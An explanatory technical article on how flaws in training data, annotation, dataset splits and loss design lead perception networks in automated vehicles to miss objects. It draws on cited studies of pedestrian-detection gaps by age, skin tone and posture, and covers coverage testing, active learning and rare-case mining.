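# Training-data quality and training errors as causes of perception failure in automated driving

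## How perception networks are trained and how training flaws reach the road

An automated vehicle's perception component turns data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points) into the objects, road layout and other facts about the scene that the vehicle needs to plan a path. Neural networks now do most of this work. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It learns to tell a pedestrian from a signpost by training on recorded drives and their labels, the answers that people or other software have attached to the recordings, rather than by following a rule written by an engineer. A missed pedestrian may therefore result from a choice made many months earlier, such as which streets to record or where an annotator put the edge of a box around an object.

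### From the recording to the labels

Two identically equipped cars recorded the public dataset nuScenes in Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR. Each camera takes its picture when the LiDAR beam passes the centre of its view, so that one image and one LiDAR sweep show nearly the same moment (*nuScenes*, 2019). If the sensors' clocks are out of sync, or their measured positions are slightly wrong, the laser points from a cyclist appear beside her in the image. Individual sensors can also fail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts such faults into hardware, environmental, calibration and software faults, and combinations of these, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense.

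Developers keep only part of what their vehicles record. According to *CrossLiDAR* (2026), the nuScenes team kept 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from 84 drives and chose some of them for variety of place, weather and lighting. Other developers filter for quality. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes a model that generates driving video, reports discarding recordings with flicker, colour stripes, dirt on the lens or overexposure. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a dataset whose developers picked every scene by hand, partly for how well they could label and locate it. Such selection improves the labels, but it probably also makes the data cleaner than what vehicles record in traffic, where low sun can blind a camera. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 specialists from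 companies and research institutes in Europe and the UK. One of them said that most datasets show sunny conditions and that networks then struggle in rain or at night.

Next, annotators label the image and the sweep. In nuScenes they did this for two moments per second, or about 40,000 of some 400,000 sweeps. They put a 3D box around each object and gave it one of 23 classes if at least one LiDAR or radar point fell on it. Under the policy in *4DLidarOpen* (2026), annotators label objects only within 150 metres, and an object in the vehicle's own lane needs only five LiDAR points. Any such rule leaves some real objects without a box, and training usually treats them as background.

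Annotators also make mistakes within the rules. Saeeda and colleagues identified 18 recurring error types from their interviews, and several have little to do with carelessness. One specialist complained of 140-page guidelines. Another described a class list from the United States that had no entry for trams. A third had seen annotators approve suggestions from automatic tools without checking them. Instructions also change as they pass from the car maker through its suppliers to the annotator.

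The developers then divide the labelled scenes into training, validation and test sets. nuScenes has 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, according to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021). Developers use the training data to set the network's parameters and the validation data to compare versions and choose settings. They hold back the test data for a final estimate of how well the network performs on new scenes. Labelled frames half a second apart are almost identical, so each scene has to stay within one set. Even then, some overlap can remain. *Towards classification-based representation learning for place recognition on LiDAR scans* (2025) reports that the nuScenes test scenes overlap heavily in recording time with the rest, and according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the splits of the nuPlan dataset can cover the same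 part of a city. When information from the test data reaches the network or its developers, which is called leakage, test scores are too high.

### What training minimises

In supervised training, the network processes an image and a sensor sweep, and a loss function measures how far its output is from the label. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of examples.

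In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Waymo trained networks with up to 500 million parameters on 50 million examples, in about 50,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. Labelling by hand is impractical at that scale. The annotation for *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* took 10,000 working hours, about 160 per square kilometre. Li and colleagues therefore trained an automatic labeller on the human-labelled part of their data, also gave it the frames before and after each moment, and used only labels with a confidence of at least 0.3. They then trained the networks on 600,000 segments with human labels, and finally on 798 segments from the public Waymo Open Dataset.

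Both of the added stages helped. In a version with 96 million parameters, the last stage alone gave a detection score of 66.8 out of 100. Adding the automatically labelled stage before it raised the score to 71.5, and adding the human-labelled stage as well raised it to 75.7. More data kept lowering the loss in the first stage, but by shrinking amounts. Li and colleagues attributed the shrinking gains to the quality of the automatic labels and the similarity of much ordinary driving, but did not separate the two effects.

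The quantity that training lowers has a name, the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ examples, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. Now sort the same examples into kinds of case, with $n_k$ examples of kind $k$ and an average loss of $L_k$ on them:

$$\hat R(\theta)=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,L_k(\theta)$$

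Each kind of case counts in proportion to its share of the data. Harm does not appear in the formula at all.

Class imbalance can be severe for networks that assign a class to every pixel. In the Waymo training frames that *CLFTv2* (2026) describes, background fills 95.5% of the pixels, vehicles 4.1% and humans 0.3%. If the training loss is a plain average over pixels, lowering the loss on background by 0.01 reduces that average as much as lowering the loss on humans by about 3.2. A network that labeled every human pixel as background and got everything else right would still classify 99.7% of pixels correctly.

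In safety engineering, risk has a different meaning than in machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization's ISO 21448 (2022) defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) presents both meanings. The training data automatically reflects frequency, but training accounts for severity only if the developer weights the loss or shows some cases more often. Otherwise, the standard classification loss treats mistaking a person for road the same as mistaking a bus for a truck.

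### How developers score a detector

For each object it finds, a detector returns a box (a position and a size), a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer sets a detection threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading the confidence score as a probability, because without a separate correction, a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that the detector is right nine times in ten.

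Precision is the share of the remaining boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the share it misses is the false negative rate. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes, scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. The boxes scored 0.70 and 0.30 are wrong because they contain, say, a signpost and a shadow, and the fourth pedestrian gets no box.

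| Threshold | Boxes kept | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the detector raises no false alarms but misses two of the four pedestrians. At 0.5, it misses one and raises one false alarm. Average precision (AP) summarises the detector's performance without choosing a threshold. In its simplest form, AP is calculated by taking the precision at each point where recall rises, counting zero for every object the detector never finds, and averaging over all the real objects. Here, AP is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69, or 69 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP.

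The score also depends on when a predicted box counts as correct. The traditional test measures how much it overlaps the labelled box, whereas nuScenes uses the distance between the two centres, so scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. Li and colleagues' largest network reached an AP of 77.1 for vehicles, 81.4 for pedestrians and 86.3 for cyclists on the harder of two difficulty levels in the Waymo Open Dataset's validation set. These were the best results among comparable methods, but they do not show which pedestrians the network missed. A child five metres ahead and an adult on a distant pavement each count as one object, although, as Abrecht and colleagues note, nearby objects usually matter more for safety. Wrong labels in the test set can also raise or lower the score.

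### From a training flaw to dangerous behaviour

A network that scores well enough goes into the vehicle, sometimes in a smaller form. Li and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter network to imitate the outputs of their largest network, then refined it on human labels. It scored 4.7% better than the same small network trained on human labels alone, but it presumably also learned some of the large network's mistakes. Speed matters too, because a correct detection that arrives late can do the same damage as a wrong one.

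Developers design the whole system for an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and times of day, in which it is supposed to work. Conditions in that domain keep changing. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which many detection datasets lack, so a detector would generally mistake the rider for a pedestrian. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual response as a data flywheel, in which developers flag wrong predictions from vehicles in service, send them back to the annotators, retrain the network and deploy it again. Each cycle repeats the steps from data selection onwards and can introduce new errors at any of them.

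ISO 21448 describes how a weakness inside such a network leads to danger on the road. It covers vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, and it explicitly includes the shortcomings of AI algorithms. Its companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a crashed program. In ISO 21448, a circumstance on the road (the triggering condition) activates an existing limitation (a functional insufficiency), and the component then gives a wrong output (an output insufficiency). That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, may lead to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

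Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with a type of stop sign that the network has never seen. The sign is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency comes from training that included no similar signs. The wrong output is the failure to recognise the sign, which leads to hazardous behaviour if the vehicle then fails to stop. The vehicle may still stop if the network mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, so the flaw can stay hidden for a long time. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The new sign would belong to the unknown hazardous group until somebody encountered it.

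### Fourteen safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch use the term "safety concern" for anything that causes a functional insufficiency in a network. They list fourteen such concerns and group them by origin.

| Origin | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Open world | Limits on how precisely anyone can specify the operational design domain; incomplete coverage of it by the data; change over time |
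| Data and dataset preparation | Leakage; poor label quality; data biases; domain mismatch |
| Network characteristics | Side effects of choices in model building; unreliable estimates of uncertainty; brittleness; incomprehensibility |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation; evaluation that ignores safety relevance; unknown predictions for rare cases |

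Domain mismatch is a systematic difference between the data used in development and the data encountered in operation, for example because the recording vehicles used a different camera. Brittleness means that a small change in the input causes a large change in the output, even though the input's meaning stays the same.

Poor labels, biases, domain mismatch and leakage are flaws in the data. The side effects of model building are training flaws because they come from the choice of loss, network design and which examples to emphasise. Incomplete coverage is an open-world concern because no finite set of recordings can include everything that happens on roads, but to developers it looks like missing training examples. It is also the problem in the case of the unseen sign. Unlike the other data flaws, leakage mainly distorts what developers believe about the network, and it causes harm when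 they release a network that is worse than its score.

A missed stop sign looks the same from outside whichever concern produced it, so Abrecht and colleagues start from the concerns instead of treating wrong outputs directly. In a variant of their example, the network can recognize stop signs but misses one because somebody has stuck a specially designed pattern in the scene. They suggest training on such patterns or cross-checking with other sensors. More recordings of ordinary stop signs would probably do little. If the sign is of an unfamiliar kind, the network needs new recordings, together with monitoring that flags unfamiliar inputs in service. If annotators have been skipping partly hidden signs because the guidelines told them to, new recordings labelled under the same guidelines will repeat the omission.

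*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) similarly distinguishes an unseen object from a shift in the data. It rates the two as equally high risks and lists a missed detection as the outcome of the shift. It recommends artificially varied training data and detectors for unfamiliar inputs to address the unseen object, and uncertainty estimates and retraining to address the data shift.

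## Rare and missing cases in the training data

A perception network can miss a pedestrian because its training set contained too few similar people, even if the sensors work and every training label is correct. Roads contain many rare kinds of objects and situations, which engineers call the long tail. Each kind hardly affects an average score, but together they are common. If 1,000 unrelated kinds each appear in one frame out of 100,000, about one frame in 100 contains at least one of them.

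### Why scarce examples lead to weak detection

Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the labels. When the data contains thousands of pedestrians, recorded from every side and in every light, few solutions fit them all, and most of those also work for new pedestrians. Many more solutions fit if the data contains only six wheelchair users. If all six crossed from left to right on a sunny day, the network can fit their labels by responding to the rim of a wheel, a dark shape on bright asphalt or the markings of the crossing, and the data doesn't rule out solutions that fail at night or when a wheelchair user is seen from behind.

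Six examples of wheelchair users among a million also barely affect the loss, because each kind of case counts in proportion to its share of the data. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, argue that people who complain of "too little data" often confuse two effects. A small group gives less statistical certainty, and it also receives less emphasis in training. A developer can increase the emphasis by giving the rare examples a larger weight, but this adds no information about what other wheelchair users look like.

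A standard classifier divides all its probability among the classes on its list, so it cannot mark an unfamiliar object as unknown. A detector usually either assigns such an object to a similar common class or treats it as background. Assigning it to a similar class may do no harm. For example, a vehicle that classifies a wheelchair user as a pedestrian will probably still brake, although it may misestimate how fast the person can move. If the detector treats the object as background, the planner receives no object to brake for.

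Abrecht and colleagues point out that a rare event with severe consequences can matter as much for safety as a frequent event with mild ones. Recording events in proportion to how often they occur on the road, the usual statistical ideal, is therefore not always the right aim for a safety-critical dataset.

### Rare classes, rare variants and rare combinations

Wheelchair users are an example of a rare class. Annotators can label them consistently only if the class list has an entry for them, or at least a clear rule about which existing class to use. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) stresses that wheelchairs also vary in appearance, though it covers wheelchair users boarding automated vehicles rather than crossing in front of them. Its dataset has 467 photographs in 192 capture groups. If the photographs within a group show much the same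 chair and setting, the dataset is closer to 192 independent examples than to 467.

A person carrying a large object is a rare variant of a common class. The object changes the person's outline and can hide the parts of the body that the detector relies on. Class counts don't show how rare such cases are, because the annotator correctly labels the person as a pedestrian and there is usually no field for the object. Counting these cases afterwards requires looking at the images again.

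The properties in a rare combination, such as a child at night in rain, may each be common in the training data. A network that handles children, darkness and rain separately may still fail when all three occur together, because their effects add up in the image: a small body covers few pixels, darkness lowers the contrast, and drops on the lens blur what is left. There are also too many combinations for any developer to collect many examples of each, since six properties with five possible values each give 15,625.

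### How many frames a rare object requires

Suppose that an object appears in a fraction $p$ of all frames and that frames are independent of each other. The chance that $n$ frames contain no example is

$$P(\text{none})=(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

If the object appears on average once in 100,000 frames, a set of 40,000 frames, about as many as nuScenes has with labels, has a 67% chance ($e^{-0.4}$) of containing no examples. A developer needs about 300,000 frames for a 95% chance of at least one example, and 10 million to expect 100. Even with 10 million frames, the count would fall below 100 almost half the time.

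Real frames are not independent, which makes the problem considerably worse. At two labelled frames per second, a wheelchair user who stays in view for five seconds appears in ten nearly identical frames. If wheelchair users appear in one frame in 100,000, but always in runs of ten, the dataset contains only one encounter per million frames.

| | Independent frames | Runs of ten frames |
|---|---|---|
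| Chance that 40,000 frames contain no example | 67% | 96% |
| Frames for a 95% chance of at least one encounter | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Frames for 100 expected encounters | 10 million | 100 million |
| Recording time for 100 encounters, at two frames per second | 1,400 hours | 14,000 hours |

The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since no fixed number of examples makes a detector reliable. A detector learns less from 100 encounters in one city district than from 100 spread across many districts.

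### What public datasets leave out

In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (2023), Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz audited six public driving datasets: KITTI, A2D2, Lyft Level 5, nuScenes, the Waymo Open Dataset and ONCE. They started from the driving task and calculated how far away a car must detect a stationary obstacle to stop before it. They assumed a dry road, braking at 7 metres per second squared and no reaction delay. The last column below adds how long the car would take to reach the obstacle if it didn't slow down.

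| Speed | Minimum braking distance | Time to collision from there |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 1.0 s |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 2.0 s |
| 130 km/h | 93 m | 2.6 s |

Most of the datasets lacked labelled objects at greater distances. At motorway speed, a car reaches an obstacle 93 metres away in less than three seconds, and a half-second delay before the brakes act would add 18 metres to the stopping distance. The LiDAR data in the Waymo Open Dataset end at 75 metres, and some annotation rules exclude objects below a certain size in the image. A detector trained only on such data could perform well in town despite having had almost no training on the distant objects for which a car on a motorway has to brake. Some newer datasets, such as *4DLidarOpen*, reach further.

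The six datasets also differ in where and when their vehicles drove. KITTI has only daytime scenes in sunny or cloudy weather. KITTI, nuScenes, Lyft Level 5 and Waymo cover only urban areas, whereas A2D2 and ONCE include motorways, country roads and tunnels. Some of the data is repetitive because vehicles keep recording while stopped at junctions or in traffic jams. Such static sequences make up 9.55% of nuScenes, and Diviš and colleagues suggest removing them.

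Their second suggestion deserves more caution. Since 99.8% of the objects appeared in the lower half of the image, a developer could shrink the field of view to make detection faster. But in a dataset with a million boxes, the remaining 0.2% is 2,000 objects, and some of them may be the unusual ones, such as a vehicle on a steep road ahead.

### Skin tone: a gap that moved between studies

Wilson and colleagues compared how well detectors find pedestrians with lighter and darker skin tones. They used street images from BDD100K, a driving dataset recorded in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller ones. This left 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in the validation set, and about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people in the training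 set.

They then ran eight detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When a predicted box had to overlap the labelled one by at least 75%, average precision was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At 50% overlap, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but placed their boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. This is less serious for a vehicle than missing someone, though a badly placed box can cause the vehicle to misjudge which side of a kerb a person is on.

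Wilson and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. It remained when they excluded partly hidden people and when they restricted the test to daylight. They then tripled the weight of darker-skinned people in training another detector, this time on BDD100K itself. Without new images, the strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The weight given to darker-skinned people in training thus seems to explain some of the weakness, but not most of the difference between the groups.

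The sample was too small for a firm conclusion. The researchers calculated that a score based on 100 people is accurate only to within 17 points, which is more than the gap they measured. Confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. The researchers still considered the effect real because it recurred across models, learning rates and stages of training, and on the larger training set.

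In a bigger test, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran eight off-the-shelf detectors on 8,311 street images and reported that, on average, they missed dark-skinned pedestrians 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned ones. Almost all of this difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points, and three of them missed light-skinned pedestrians more often.

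In the final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, the overall skin-tone gap is 0.44 percentage points, and the two outliers no longer appear. YOLOX, for example, missed 4.19% of light-skinned and 3.47% of dark-skinned people in dry weather. The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems* reports the first version's numbers and King's College London's explanation that a major cause was training data with more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues' counts confirm this imbalance in BDD100K, but the final results show little skin-tone gap that it could explain.

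Two later tests on FACET, a set of general photographs of people, had conflicting results. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that one detector recognised lighter-skinned people better than darker-skinned people in good light, but recognised both groups about equally well in artificially dimmed images. These results depended on sample size. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that a newer detector, YOLO11, had better recall for darker-skinned people, but describes the differences between groups as generally small. Low contrast could plausibly cause detectors to miss more dark-skinned people at night, but these results do not consistently show this.

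### Children: a stable gap with an unsettled cause

The age gap, by contrast, remained in the final version, where Li, Sarro and colleagues report that the detectors missed children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults. All eight detectors showed the gap. The table gives the results of a run with all the children and a random 80% of the adults.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
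|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 14.3% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.4% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.5% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The two detectors that missed the fewest people overall were also the ones that were about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. A developer who chose from these detectors by overall miss rate would also choose well for children, but could easily underestimate how much of the remaining risk falls on them.

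Li, Sarro and colleagues attribute the age gap to size. Children have smaller bounding boxes than adults, and the pedestrians that the detectors missed had smaller boxes than those they found. A calculation in *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset for thermal cameras, supports this. It considers a car at 100 km/h that must detect a pedestrian at 50 metres, where a child one metre tall would be only 16.5 or 23.3 pixels high, depending on the camera. Contrast explains little of the gap, which was between 18 and 21 points at all three contrast levels, and rain hardly changed it.

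However, the match between two size distributions does not prove that size is the cause, because children may also be rare in the detectors' training data. In the test images, they made up 591 of 20,115 pedestrians with an age label, or 2.9%. Li, Sarro and colleagues checked for imbalance by reducing the adults to 80, 60, 40 and then 20% of their original number, and the gap remained. But they changed only the test data and did not retrain the detectors, so the check shows that the measurement is robust but does not show whether more children in training would help. Separating the two explanations would require comparing children and adults with boxes of equal height, and then retraining the same detector with more children.

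Size probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Even then, optics would not be the only cause, because a detector must also be trained on examples of adults who look small at a distance, and audits show that distant objects are scarce in the labels.

### Posture: rarity is not the whole explanation

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, did control for size, but compared postures instead of ages or skin tones. They tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in 34,720 images from 31 European cities, far more than the earlier tests used. They derived each pedestrian's posture from labelled joints.

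The detectors tended to miss people with parallel legs or straight elbows and people seen from the side. The same pattern appeared among pedestrians at least 110 pixels tall. Missing people seen from the side is the most worrying, because they are usually crossing the vehicle's path.

How common a posture was does not predict detector performance very well. The detectors did worse on pedestrians with parallel legs, who made up only 38.9% of the total, which fits the idea that rare cases suffer. But they also did worse on pedestrians with straight elbows, who made up 74.7%. Side views were harder than back views despite being slightly more common (31.3% versus 30.1%). Shape probably matters, because a person standing with arms down looks like a narrow post from the side. The detectors were trained partly on other datasets, where the proportions may differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

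Hidden legs raised miss rates much more than posture did. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector ALFNet's miss rate was 31.7 percentage points higher for people whose left ankle was hidden than for people whose left ankle was visible. For Cascade R-CNN, which had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between groups, the gap was 8.8 points. Hiding the head or upper body had less effect. Bent elbows, which often go with carrying things, did not hurt detection in general, but the wardrobe the man was carrying probably would if it covered his legs.

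None of these tests evaluated a complete vehicle. A production system combines many successive frames from several cameras, often with LiDAR and radar data, so a detector's miss rate on single images is weak evidence of how often the vehicle fails to detect a person. The miss rate is more useful for finding weaknesses in the training data or the network.

### Finding the gaps

The simplest tool is a coverage table. The developer lists the properties that matter in the operational design domain, such as road type, weather, light, object class and distance, and counts the examples in each cell. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how developers turn coverage into requirements before the drives begin. Some requirements concern the labels, such as a minimum number of different traffic signs. Others concern the surroundings, such as the distance driven in each country, in cities, on motorways, by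 day and by night. Planning the drives then becomes an optimisation problem of filling as many cells as possible in the fewest kilometres.

The data of Li, Sarro and colleagues show what such a table reveals.

| Test data | Adults | Children | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | 4,568 | 233 | 4.9% |
| EuroCity, day | 4,498 | 100 | 2.2% |
| EuroCity, night | 4,165 | 68 | 1.6% |
| BDD100K, day and night | 6,293 | 190 | 2.9% |

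Night images make up about a quarter of the 5,917 images with labelled pedestrians, and rain images make up about 7% of those whose weather the annotators could determine. If age, light and weather were unrelated, there would be roughly 150 children at night and about ten at night in rain. The real numbers are lower because children go out less after dark. The published miss rates at night are consistent with a total of 71 children, and the miss rates in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 children. There may well be no children at night in rain.

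Coverage tables contain only the properties that somebody thought to list. Abrecht and colleagues argue that no description of the operational design domain can specify every colour and texture. They therefore recommend recording in many real situations, so that unspecified details enter the data by chance, which happens much less on a test track. Data can also fill every cell in a table and still lack variety. Diviš and colleagues measured how far each dataset's distribution of pedestrian distances was from uniform, and found that Lyft Level 5 was closest and KITTI furthest. However, a dataset with evenly distributed distances could still come entirely from one street on one afternoon.

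Slice-based testing measures results instead of counts. A slice is a subset of the test data whose members share a property, and the developer calculates the miss rate or average precision for each slice separately. Diviš and colleagues propose defining the slices by braking distance, so that a detector gets one score for objects that matter at 50 km/h and another for those that matter at 130 km/h, and then averaging the scores. This keeps good results on thousands of nearby cars from masking a network's failures beyond 55 metres.

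Small slices give unreliable numbers. If a detector misses 10 of 20 children in rain, the true miss rate could be anywhere between about 27% and 73%. If it finds all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. In very large slices, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues had nearly 195,000 pedestrians, so they also calculated a measure of effect size that does not depend on the number of people. A developer who tests hundreds of slices will find some that look bad by chance alone, so a suspicious slice needs a second test on new data.

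Both methods need known properties, but measuring density in feature space does not. The network represents each image or object as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, and those it processes in a similar way have vectors close together. The developer calculates the vectors for all training examples and then measures how far the vector of a new recording is from its nearest neighbours. A large distance means that the training data contain few similar examples. An engineer can then look at the isolated examples and may find, for instance, a group of mobility scooters that was not listed in any table.

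This method works only to the extent that the network's features separate unfamiliar objects from familiar ones. If the network was never trained to distinguish wheelchairs from bicycles, their feature vectors may lie close together, making wheelchairs seem well covered by the training data. Using features from a separate network with broader training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

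### Active learning, step by step

Once developers know that something is missing, they have to find examples of it in recordings that nobody has labelled. Annotators can process only a small part of these. Active learning uses the network itself to choose which part:

1. Train the network on the labelled data available.
2. Run it on the unlabelled frames and give each frame a score for how informative its label would be.
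3. Select a batch with high scores, while avoiding near-duplicates.
4. Have annotators label the batch, add it to the training data, retrain and start again.

The methods differ mainly in the second and third steps. *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) compares its own method with several established ones. Entropy selection picks the examples whose predicted probabilities are most evenly spread. Coreset selection ignores uncertainty and repeatedly picks the example whose feature vector is furthest from those already selected. BADGE selects examples that would change the network's parameters strongly and in different directions. PPAL, designed for object detection, combines uncertainty, adjusted for each example's difficulty, with a similarity measure for each class.

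Entropy is easy to work out by hand. For class probabilities $p_c$ it is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

If the network gives an object a 50% probability of being a pedestrian and a 50% probability of being a signpost, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible value for two classes. At 98% signpost and 2% pedestrian, the entropy is 0.14 bits. If the object is a pedestrian, the second prediction is more dangerous, but its low entropy puts it near the bottom of the annotators' queue.

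Uncertainty scores systematically miss such cases because they measure how far the network is from a firm answer, and nothing in training without counterexamples makes that answer less firm. The problem is worse in object detection, because an object that the detector assigns to the background gets no box and therefore often no score. A frame with a clear road and one overlooked wheelchair user looks easy. If annotators have consistently left out people half hidden by parked cars, the network has learned to confidently classify them as background, and active learning based on its uncertainty will not recover them.

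Combining the uncertainty scores of individual objects into one score for the frame also causes problems. If a frame contains 20 cars that the detector recognises with near certainty and one object with an entropy of 1 bit, the average is about 0.05 bits, so the frame looks uninteresting. Using the maximum would select this frame, but it would also select every frame with a blurred, distant shape that no annotator could identify. Using the sum favours crowded streets.

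Developers can find some rare cases by training several networks and selecting frames in which their outputs differ. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting values may all make the same error, which this comparison would miss, so it helps to compare outputs from different sensors, such as a camera and LiDAR. An upright cluster of laser points without a matching camera box is a good candidate for labelling. So is an object that the detector finds, loses for a second and finds again, because the frames before and after suggest that it was there throughout.

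### Measuring the gain over random selection

More labels usually improve a detector no matter how they are chosen, so a selection method has to beat random selection with the same number of labels. For this reason, *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* includes a baseline that picks its samples at random in each round.

Whether a gain on rare cases is noticeable depends on the metric. Suppose people with large loads make up 0.1% of pedestrians in the test set, and better selection of training data raises the detector's recall on them from zero to 100%. Recall for all pedestrians rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Gains on a rare class are easier to see in mAP, which weights all classes equally. With ten classes, a 20-point improvement in one raises mAP by 2 points. A selection method may therefore close a dangerous gap without beating random selection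 on mAP, and another may beat it only by improving detection of distant cars.

The advantage of a good selection method over random selection also depends on the pool of recordings. In a public dataset, somebody has already picked out the interesting scenes, so random selection finds a fair number of unusual ones. In raw recordings from a fleet, it almost never does. If an object appears in one of every 100,000 frames, a random sample of 1,000 frames has about a 1% chance of containing it. Gains on a curated benchmark are therefore a poor guide to gains in production, where the advantage could be much larger. Random samples are still useful for checking how the network performs on ordinary driving. Because they are chosen without using the network's output, they also sometimes reveal an error that it makes often and with high confidence.

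### Mining for a known gap

Active learning selects examples that are difficult for the network. If developers already know that they need examples of wheelchair users, they can search for them directly. In rare-example mining, they collect a few dozen examples, train a small classifier to recognise similar ones and run it over the archive. Annotators confirm or reject the results, and developers use the confirmed ones to improve the classifier for the next round.

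Even a mediocre filter saves annotators a lot of work. Suppose 100 frames in an archive of 10 million show a wheelchair user, and a filter finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other frames. An annotator would need 14 hours to check the roughly 10,080 flagged frames at five seconds each, compared with nearly 14,000 hours for the whole archive. However, the 20 frames that the filter misses are probably the least typical ones, such as those showing a chair from the front or half hidden by a car, and so possibly the most useful for training.

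TALISMAN, a 2022 method cited in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* (2025), applies this search to active learning and targets rare classes and slices. Methods of this type start from a few examples of the missing case and favour unlabelled images that resemble them, but give less weight to each additional image of the same kind. A batch selected for wheelchair users, for example, then shows many different people rather than repeated views of one person.

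Vehicles in service can help find rare cases. A fleet trigger is an onboard rule or small network that saves a recording when something noteworthy happens, for instance when the driver brakes hard but the software would have continued, or when camera and radar readings conflict. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected more than nine billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. A situation that occurs once in a million miles would have come up about 9,000 times. At that scale, the difficulty is recognising and saving such cases rather than encountering them.

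They also describe a system at Waymo in which a model called the Critic flags poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles and sends these cases to a simulator. Triggers of this kind catch a perception error only if it affects the driving. If the perception system overlooks a pedestrian who then waits at the kerb, nobody brakes, the drive looks normal and the recording is discarded, although the same error would be dangerous a second later. Triggers based on disagreement between sensors can catch some of these errors.

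With a vision-language model, a developer can search the archive for a rare case without already having an example of it. These models learn from images paired with text and convert both into vectors in the same space, so the vector for a photograph of a wheelchair user is close to the vector for the phrase "wheelchair user". The developer calculates a vector for every archived frame once, then types a description such as "person pushing a wheelchair at night" and gets the frames ranked by similarity to it. Trying a new description takes seconds, so the method suits combinations that no coverage table lists. Abbaspour and colleagues list selection with such models as a standard part of a current data pipeline.

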